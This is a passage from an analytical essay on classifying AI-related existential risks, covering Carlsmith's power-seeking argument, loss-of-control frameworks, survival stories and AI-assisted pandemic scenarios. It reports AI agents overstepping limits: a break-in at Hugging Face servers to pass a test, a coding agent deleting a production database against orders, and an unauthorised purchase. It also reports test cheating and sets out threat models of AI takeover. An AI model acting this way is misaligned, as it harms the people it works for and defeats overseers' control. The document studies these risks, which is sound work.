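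Defenders of classification by cause can reply that we need it to decide who is responsible. Hugging Face can work out what to repair from how the attackers got in, but not who should pay for the repairs or who must change their behaviour. The damage to the servers would look the same if criminals had done it, but then the police would look for them. Since OpenAI's agents did it, people have to ask whether OpenAI took enough care.

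This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for investigating causes than for sorting them into classes. Calling the break-in "misalignment", or recording "AI" as the entity, doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent. For that we need to know who decided to run the tests without monitors, what the team that saw the warning signs in May did about them, and what precautions a careful company would have taken. Critch and Russell's questions come closest to covering these points, which is also why they are so hard to answer.

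The classes are more useful for prevention. Companies can reduce misuse by checking who their customers are, but this would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI itself was using the model. OpenAI now plans to train its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. That might have prevented the July attack, but it would do little to stop a criminal who gives a model tasks it can complete.

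Measures against one cause can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a system that follows its user's wishes more faithfully could also serve a malicious user better. A developer who considered only the steps of an attack might not notice this conflict, because the attack could look the same whether the fault lay with the system's goals or the user's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment need not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse. To guard against misuse of aligned systems, they recommend making AI more robust, using methods that keep it under control, and above all governing it well.

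## A takeover by an AI system whose goals nobody intended

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, which OpenAI did not want them to do. The best-known account of how AI could end humanity's future begins in a similar way, but with a far more capable system. In this account, training gives the system a goal that its developers never intended, the system acquires power because power helps it reach that goal, and people lose control of the world and perhaps die.

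The cause in this scenario is the unintended goal, the mechanism is the pursuit of power, and the outcome is extinction or permanent disempowerment. None of these guarantees the next. A system could have an unintended goal and never seek power, or seek power and fail to get it. It could also gain power and still let people live fairly well, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

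### How a system could acquire the wrong goal

Developers shape the goals of a modern AI system indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour during training. What the system learns to pursue depends on what they reward and on the situations they train it in. One possible fault is specification gaming, in which the system collects a flawed reward without doing what the developers wanted. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its sensor detects no dust might learn to cover the sensor.

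Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is sound but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. If all the dirt in the training houses was in the kitchen, the cleaning robot might learn to drive to the kitchen. Nobody would notice the error until the robot was in someone's home and ignored a muddy hall.

In 2022 Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used this distinction to sort other researchers' accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. They recorded the technical cause (specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or a mixture) separately from the path to catastrophe, which was either misaligned systems seeking power or the interaction of several systems. Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, the best-known version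 of the takeover argument, under both technical causes, with power-seeking as the path. Recording the cause separately is useful because either fault can lead to the same path, but the two need different remedies. A better reward would stop the robot from covering its sensor, but it would not help the robot that learned to drive to the kitchen, because that robot's reward was already correct.

### Why a harmless goal might lead to power

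Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. Two ideas explain why even a goal this silly is dangerous.

Bostrom calls the first the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could understand physics, economics and human psychology better than any living person and still use all of that knowledge to make paperclips.

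The second idea is instrumental convergence, which means that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. The machine will make no more paperclips if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More steel, electricity, computing power and money would let it make more paperclips. People want those resources too, and they might also try to change the machine's goal, so it has a reason to get them out of the way. The same reasoning works about as well for a machine that counts grains of sand or looks for a cure for cancer.

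The orthogonality thesis allows for a highly intelligent machine with a worthless goal, and instrumental convergence explains why such a machine might be dangerous without hating anyone. But neither idea shows that developers will build one, or that it would succeed in taking over. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that whether resources or continued operation would be worth pursuing depends on the particular system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

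### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the scenario as six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

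| | Premise | Part of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will become possible and affordable to build such systems. | precondition |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | pressure behind the cause |
| 3 | It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | cause |
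| 4 | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | mechanism |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | from mechanism to outcome |
| 6 | This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | how to classify the outcome |

Carlsmith's third premise partly combines the cause and the mechanism, because it describes the faulty systems as ones that would seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts his argument and separates the two more clearly. In its version, some systems are misaligned, and some of those will seek power to achieve their goals.

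The gap between the fourth and fifth premises is large. A trillion dollars of damage would be a historic disaster, but it would also alert everyone to the danger, and people could respond. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single machine to seize the world overnight, since he counts the combined power of many systems, but it does require the response to fail. He thinks this is a real danger because, unlike radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, a capable system that was seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it.

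He is more cautious about a popular analogy, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are cleverer, so cleverer machines would control ours. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers can shape many aspects of the systems they build.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's rough estimate was 5 per cent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Small changes in the six probabilities can change the product a lot. If all six were equal, raising each from about 61 per cent to about 68 per cent would double the product from 5 to 10 per cent. Carlsmith calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and says that his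 main aim is to lay out the argument so that people can discuss it.

### Could such a clever system keep such a foolish goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object to an older, shorter version of the argument. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

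Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, their term for skill at finding the means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with games. Computers already play chess and Go far better than any human, but this skill threatens nobody, because the programs consider nothing beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that is told to maximise its performance and works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. Eventually it may conclude that killing all humans is the safest course. To reach that conclusion, it has to consider the world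 outside the game. Humans do this too, but an adult who does it while playing against a small child may decide to lose, because the point was for both of them to enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognise the relevance of power stations to chess could not also recognise that some things matter more than chess. They find no principled reason why it could do the first but not the second.

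One answer is that a machine can consider other values without coming to care about them, because it would judge them by the goal it already has. The chess computer might well ask whether human lives matter more than winning. But if it values things only for how much they contribute to winning, it will conclude that human lives don't matter more. It would also have a reason not to change its goal, since it would probably win fewer games if it came to care about something else.

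Müller and Cannon anticipate two responses. Someone could claim that no goal is really better than any other, but they say that anyone who relies on this assumption should state and defend it. Or a machine might realise that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to act on the insight. They reply that this possibility needs support, and that an argument that included it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That seems right, but a machine that knew it was doing wrong and carried on would be just as dangerous, whether or not the argument needed the thesis.

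Another answer is that the argument only needs some systems to keep bad goals. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, but plenty of intelligent people never do. One of them also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong for readers to criticise, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* The conclusion in that post is that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence, which is true if even one such machine is possible.

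This defence shows very little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend a bare theoretical possibility and then treat hostile AI as likely, which may lead them to give work on AI too high a priority. The criticism is fair, because the theoretical possibility of a brilliant paperclip-maker doesn't show that companies are at all likely to produce one by training systems to be useful assistants.

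Carlsmith's version avoids this problem because his third premise is about what developers will find hard in practice. He also tries not to rely on the idea of a machine that maximises a fixed measure of success, which is the picture of intelligence that Müller and Cannon attack. Their point still raises the question of whether, in training, systems become easier to align as they get better at reflecting, or only get better at pursuing what they already pursue. A philosophical argument about the word "intelligence" can't settle that. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage, and that they may have overlooked a sound argument for existential risk.

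### What today's systems show

The best evidence about such a takeover concerns its cause. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe three kinds of incident in which AI systems did not do as people told them. Some systems cheated to get high scores on tests. A coding system deleted a company's entire production database after someone had explicitly told it not to change anything. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but Operator bought it, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before any purchase.

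These incidents don't all show that a system had an unintended goal. Operator and the coding system may just have handled their instructions carelessly. Cheating is better evidence, because the system seems to pursue a high score instead of what the developers wanted. The break-in of July 2026 is stronger evidence still, because the agents had not simply misunderstood their tasks.

The break-in also provides some evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agents gained access to other people's computers as a means to an end. But they did not seek lasting power over anybody, and the main model had not been released, so the break-in falls far short of the high-impact power-seeking by deployed systems in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

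The fifth premise is that AI systems would keep their gains permanently, even as governments and companies tried to take them back. Events so far provide little evidence about this, and nobody can test it without a disaster, so estimates of its likelihood have to rest on argument. A person could accept all the evidence that training produces unintended goals and still think a successful takeover very unlikely, because people would notice early and still control the power stations, the armies and the legal system. Someone who expects AI systems to be running much of what people now control will be less reassured.

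### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines how humanity might survive AI. It starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means capable of threatening humanity's survival. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and each could fail in two main ways.

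The first premise would fail if there were a technical plateau, Cappelen and colleagues' term for scientific obstacles that stop anyone from building such systems. They doubt we can count on one. Even if superintelligence is impossible, millions of systems with human-level abilities might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons. Some sceptics argue that bigger language models will never learn to plan properly, or that developers will run out of human-made data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years, the period they consider.

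The first premise would also fail if humanity banned the research, an outcome Cappelen and colleagues call a cultural plateau. A ban would be hard to agree on, since every developer stands to gain from continuing while everyone shares the danger. A bad accident might change people's minds, especially if an AI system had clearly caused it and no small adjustment would have prevented it. The July break-in is a weak candidate because people can easily blame the company's missing monitors instead of the technology. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a safety measure that prevents a moderate accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed, leaving humanity exposed to a much worse accident later. They don't recommend letting accidents happen, but they think researchers should plan how to make use of those that occur.

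The second premise would fail if powerful systems had no reason to destroy us, a survival story called alignment. Alignment in this sense requires only indifference to people, not kindness or wisdom. A system that cared about nothing except obscure mathematics could qualify. But even an indifferent system might compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Companies may also not settle for indifferent systems. If a company built a powerful system that immediately flew off into space and left humanity in peace, its engineers would build another that the company could use.

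In the remaining story, oversight, some systems would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks add up over time. A yearly risk of one in a thousand, for example, comes to about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a thousand. The total can stay much lower if safety keeps improving. If the yearly risk starts at one in a thousand and falls steadily, halving every century, the total is only about 13 per cent, however long humanity goes on. Cappelen and colleagues would probably find this too hopeful, because they expect safety to fall behind from time to time as systems gain new abilities.

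They treat the four stories as layers of protection and estimate the chance that all of them fail. Each figure in the table is the probability an imaginary person gives to a layer working if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
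| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the danger has to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. They hope this approach will shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who usually only have to find a weak point in somebody else's story of destruction. However, the estimate depends on how the question is divided. Someone who has no idea and assigns 50 per cent to every step gets 6.25 per cent from Cappelen's four layers but 1.6 per cent from Carlsmith's six premises. The two totals also measure different things. Carlsmith estimates the chance that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity before 2070. Cappelen and colleagues cover thousands of years, include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, and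 deliberately set aside whether the end would come through weapons, a virus or a gradual economic process.

### When lost control becomes existential

Cappelen and colleagues use "not surviving" to cover extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy. In near-extinction, the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The term excludes what they call mere loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

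If AI systems took over the government of the world and people flourished under them, humanity would have survived by this definition. Carlsmith's fifth premise would probably still be true of that world, because nearly everyone would have lost power for good, and by his sixth it would then be an existential catastrophe. He wants to avoid disempowerment *imposed* on us by systems we no longer control, but he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. Under Greaves's definition, whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on how good the future was, as with the human dictatorship.

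In a less happy version, which is harder to classify, the machines might keep humanity in something like a wildlife refuge, safe and fed but confined. Cappelen and colleagues list this among the ways alignment could save us, but admit in a footnote that it may not fully count as survival because it might restrict people's autonomy so much. No clear amount of freedom separates a refuge from a well-governed country, just as no clear number of survivors separates near-extinction from a small population.

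Policy documents usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, whether or not it governs anybody. Stix and colleagues compare two definitions that emerged from wide consultation. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts prepared for governments, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, the European wording covers the coding system that wiped a database, since nobody had managed to direct it reliably, but the international wording doesn't, because the system's users could easily regain control.

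Even under the stricter wording, losing control of AI systems is an existential catastrophe only if what the systems then do destroys most of the value of humanity's future and recovery is very unlikely. An AI system that copied itself onto thousands of poorly protected computers and used them to send advertisements forever would be outside anyone's control, and nobody could see how to regain it, but the result would only be a nuisance. Having "no clear path" back isn't quite enough to make recovery very unlikely, because people sometimes find a path that was not clear beforehand. An existential catastrophe is also possible without any loss of control, since a dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly could ruin humanity's future.

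Stix and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to stop. They put the database and the unwanted purchase here, and don't count either as loss of control. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is very costly to contain, but people can contain it. In one scenario they cite, an AI system locks administrators out of critical computers, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. *Strict* loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

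They based these degrees on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. These counts reflect which scenarios researchers have described in detail, and may have little to do with which are likely. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

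Stix and colleagues also use the same estimate of economic damage to measure both the severity and the persistence of a loss of control, so their graph can't show a scenario that does little economic damage but lasts forever. They leave human disempowerment out of the report because it is so uncertain. This excludes a world in which AI systems hold all the power and the economy prospers, even though permanent disempowerment is the outcome in Carlsmith's argument. It also excludes scenarios in which people lose their influence without a takeover.

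It may be hard to say when control was lost, since people may be on course for a catastrophe before anything has visibly gone wrong. If a misaligned system had made itself almost impossible to remove but was still behaving well, there would be no economic damage to measure. On the expected-value definition, however, the existential catastrophe would already have happened, as in the case of the secretly permanent dictatorship.

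## A pandemic started with the help of AI

A misaligned AI system might start a pandemic to get people out of its way, but people could start the same pandemic for quite different reasons. Suppose the virus is always the same, highly infectious and usually fatal, and consider four ways it might get out:

- A terrorist group makes it with advice from an AI model and releases it.
- Scientists who use AI to design viruses for vaccine research let one escape.
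- A misaligned AI system expects people to interfere with its goal, and pays or tricks some of them into making and releasing the virus.
- Two rival states each fear that AI will give the other better biological weapons. Both start secret programmes, and one of them uses the virus in a crisis.

Once people are infecting one another, the mechanism is the same in all four cases, so a vaccine works equally well whoever released the virus. But a measure that keeps the virus from getting out may work against only one cause. The table shows roughly which safeguards would help.

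| Safeguard | Terrorists | Laboratory accident | Misaligned AI | Arms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who uses an AI model | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| Careful containment in laboratories | no | yes | no | against leaks |
| Keeping AI agents within their tasks | no | no | yes | no |
| Treaties and inspections | no | no | no | yes |
| Detecting outbreaks early | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Isolation, vaccines and treatment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
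| Refuges with stored food | yes | yes | less | yes |

Checking customers would not stop the vaccine scientists, who would pass the check, or a state that builds its own models. Governments therefore have reason to pay for both kinds of safeguard. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of exercises at the American research organisation RAND. Its proposals include better intelligence and monitoring of proliferation, which depend on who is planning what, and better biological surveillance and early warning, which mostly don't.

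Chin describes the risk from biological and similar weapons as deliberate misuse by people. Precautions against misuse alone would not address laboratory accidents or misaligned AI systems, though either could release the same virus.

The cause of a release can affect how the pandemic unfolds. Terrorists could release the virus in several cities at once, while an accident usually begins in one place. A laboratory that reported an escape immediately would give doctors more time to respond, but its managers might hide it for fear of blame. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that the prospect of blame discourages people from taking risks but also encourages them to conceal the risks they have taken. A hostile AI system could do even more harm by spreading false information about the outbreak or looking for survivors.

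### Three questions and three defences

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors ask how a catastrophe that could wipe out humanity would start, how it would reach a global scale, and how it would reach everyone. They match each question with a defence. *Prevention* keeps the catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction.

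They classify the start by how many people it takes to cause the harm, and by what those people know and want. The terrorist attack is a malicious risk because a small group intends the harm. The laboratory escape is an accident because a small group knew it could happen but didn't want it to. They call a risk unseen if a small group causes harm it did not foresee. They include in this category an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives, because they reasoned in 2020 that nobody knew of a learning algorithm that could behave this way. So many people have since warned about such systems that "accident" seems a better label for the risk if a developer builds one today.

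The arms race is harder to classify. They count a military unit as a small group, so a deliberate release by one unit looks malicious, but they class wars as conflict risks because wars involve large numbers of people. The label affects what one should do, because they recommend combating extremism for malicious risks, and institutions and customs that help states cooperate for conflict risks, since in most wars some agreement would have left everyone better off.

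All four pandemics reach a global scale through a long series of moderate steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this cascading, in contrast to an asteroid strike, which can do worldwide damage before anyone can react. A cascade leaves time to respond, but a response is far more effective in the early weeks. If cases double every week, a thousand become a million in ten weeks, and a government that acts three weeks sooner has an eighth as many cases to deal with.

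*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes two scenarios by Gopal and colleagues in which a pandemic causes civilisation to collapse. In the "wildfire" scenario, disease disrupts food, water, electricity and policing. In the "stealth" scenario, people have no symptoms for a long time, and most of humanity is infected before anybody knows about the disease. Early warning that relies on sick people visiting a doctor would help in the first scenario but not much in the second.

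To kill everyone directly, the virus would also have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a well-stocked shelter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a pandemic a vector risk at this stage, because people carry the danger with them. It becomes an agency risk if somebody deliberately targets the survivors, as a misaligned AI system might. This is why the table rates refuges as less effective against such a system, which could anticipate where people would hide. Extinction might also come indirectly, if the survivors could never rebuild and a later disaster killed them, though how likely this is remains an open question.

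Resilience also varies from place to place. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand various global catastrophes, found none that was resilient against all of them. Australia did best across the widest range of scenarios. Being an island and growing its own food were among the factors that most often helped a region. But even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries, and a country that closes its borders to keep out a virus may lose some of that trade and cooperation.

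### Multiplying the failures

Humanity goes extinct only if all three defences fail. Let c be the probability that a catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global once it starts, and e the probability that it kills everyone once it is global. The probability of extinction is c × g × e.

To use invented figures, suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a terrorist group starts a deadly outbreak by the end of this century, a 25 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that the catastrophe leaves no survivors. The chance of a global catastrophe is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1 per cent. The chance of extinction is a hundredth of that, or 0.01 per cent.

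Extinction of this kind can't be more likely than a global catastrophe, because the virus would have to cause a global catastrophe first. How much less likely it is depends only on e, the chance that a global pandemic would kill everyone, however often outbreaks begin. If e is 1 in 100, global catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as extinction, and if e is one half, it is twice as likely. The case for a large gap therefore depends on the third defence, which is how hard it is to kill the last people.

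The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which senior leaders responded to a fictional virus that extremists had engineered with the help of AI. In the scenario, the virus caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. Such a pandemic would be one of the worst disasters in history, yet more than 99 per cent of the world's people would survive it. It would not meet the strict definition of a global catastrophe, which requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, but it would easily meet a looser one that ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions, which requires 10 million deaths.

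The next table gives invented figures for all four causes.

| Cause | Starts (c) | Becomes global (g) | Kills everyone (e) | Global catastrophe (c × g) | Extinction (c × g × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 4% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory accident | 15% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0075% |
| Misaligned AI | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Arms race | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

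On these figures, a laboratory accident is three times as likely as a misaligned system to cause a global catastrophe, but the misaligned system is about 13 times as likely to cause extinction. A misaligned system is unlikely to start a pandemic, but if it did, it would also work against the response and pursue the survivors. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible this century might therefore begin with laboratory safety, and someone concerned only with extinction might begin with AI, even if they agreed on every number in the table.

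Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction. In the terrorists' case, lowering c by two percentage points achieves as much as lowering e by half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that we should compare how many times a given sum could halve each probability, not how many percentage points it could remove. A small budget might go entirely to one defence, but they think a large enough budget should fund all three, because the cheap improvements to any one defence run out.

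The formula treats each cause separately and leaves out how the defences affect one another, as the paper acknowledges. For instance, travel restrictions could slow both the virus and the search for a treatment.

### Classifying by what breaks and how it spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a disaster by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow this. A critical system is anything whose disruption could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the body's organs to the food supply. In a pandemic, the virus attacks the body and spreads by copying itself and travelling with people through airports and other transport hubs.

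This approach shows what dangers with unrelated causes have in common. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could each block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Someone who studied the three separately might recommend deflecting asteroids and dismantling warheads but never consider ways to produce food with little sunlight, which would help after any of them. Similarly, Avin and colleagues suggest preparing for life with restricted human contact, which would be useful in many pandemics.

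Their first two dimensions, however, can't distinguish pandemics by how they began. They give the example of a disease that emerges because governments spent too little on monitoring animals, and the same disease escaping from a laboratory. Only the third dimension separates these cases, because it records the cause as a list of what people failed to do. For the escape, the list would include individual staff mistakes, badly designed incentives at the laboratory and weak international monitoring. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly say that natural and engineered pandemics might need different policies even if they damaged the same systems and spread in the same way.

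A third scheme, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, also dates from 2018. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, it groups existential hazards by how the world is vulnerable and exposed to them. In a pandemic, the hazard is the virus. People are vulnerable if they have no immunity, or if their city runs out of food when lorry drivers fall ill, and they are exposed if the virus can reach them. A vaccine makes people less vulnerable, and closing an island's port makes the islanders less exposed, though the virus is as dangerous as before. This is a useful reminder that the harm from a pandemic started with AI's help depends on more than what a model might help somebody make. Two countries could face the same virus, and one could suffer far more because its hospitals and food supply were already close to failing.

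### Could it really kill everyone?

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

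They concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence. People could also survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. But an AI system that secretly organised the industrial production of far more powerful greenhouse gases could, in principle, make the whole planet uninhabitable.

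The team also considered disease a plausible threat, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, because the AI system would have to reach them some other way.

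According to Vermeer, none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. If he is right, 0.5 per cent is too high a value of e for a laboratory accident, because nobody would be pursuing the isolated survivors.

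*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligent system need not restrict itself to means that the RAND team had thought of. This is true, but it makes the danger very hard to study, since no list of means could be long enough. A better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had gained control of humanity in a similar way could take as long as it needed to kill the rest, or have people do it.

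One reader replied that RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but the objection still matters for existential risk. A terrorist group with no means of governing anyone would have to kill nearly everybody to end humanity's future. A misaligned AI system might only need a pandemic bad enough to break human resistance, after which it could permanently disempower the survivors. A pandemic that humanity could recover from if terrorists caused it could therefore be an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI did, even with the same number of deaths.

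In a review from the University of Cambridge, ÓhÉigeartaigh examines what could kill everyone and how likely it is. He finds the chance of extinction from natural threats extremely low, and says he knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. By one estimate, epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, which is still short of extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people.

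The risk from engineered diseases is more uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who consider extinction caused mainly by such a disease extremely unlikely but don't rule it out, and Ord, who puts the chance at 1 in 30 over the coming century. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction may be more plausible from one or more pathogens combined with other disasters than from disease alone, though he considers total extinction very hard to bring about even then.

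He also reports a danger to which the usual reasons for expecting survivors might not apply. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group thought these organisms would probably escape both their natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they spread through soil and water, an isolated community could not protect itself just by avoiding visitors.

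ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that, of the ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe, loss of control over a highly capable system is the most directly linked to extinction. He cautions that there are no similar extinctions to learn from.

### What AI adds at present

The best AI models outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge, which suggests that they could greatly help someone with bad intentions. But these tests don't measure whether a model can help someone do the physical work, such as growing cells in a dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with real laboratory work.

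In a study between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a virus that was a safe stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

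The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

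Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and is quite unlikely to have tripled people's chances in a typical task.

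The participants' views are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

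The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but so few people did that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. The trial may also make the work look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A terrorist group would have to obtain everything and put the steps together itself.

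Other limits of the trial suggest that its result understates the danger. The models tested date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. People may also get better at using AI, although participants who used it more were not noticeably more successful. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

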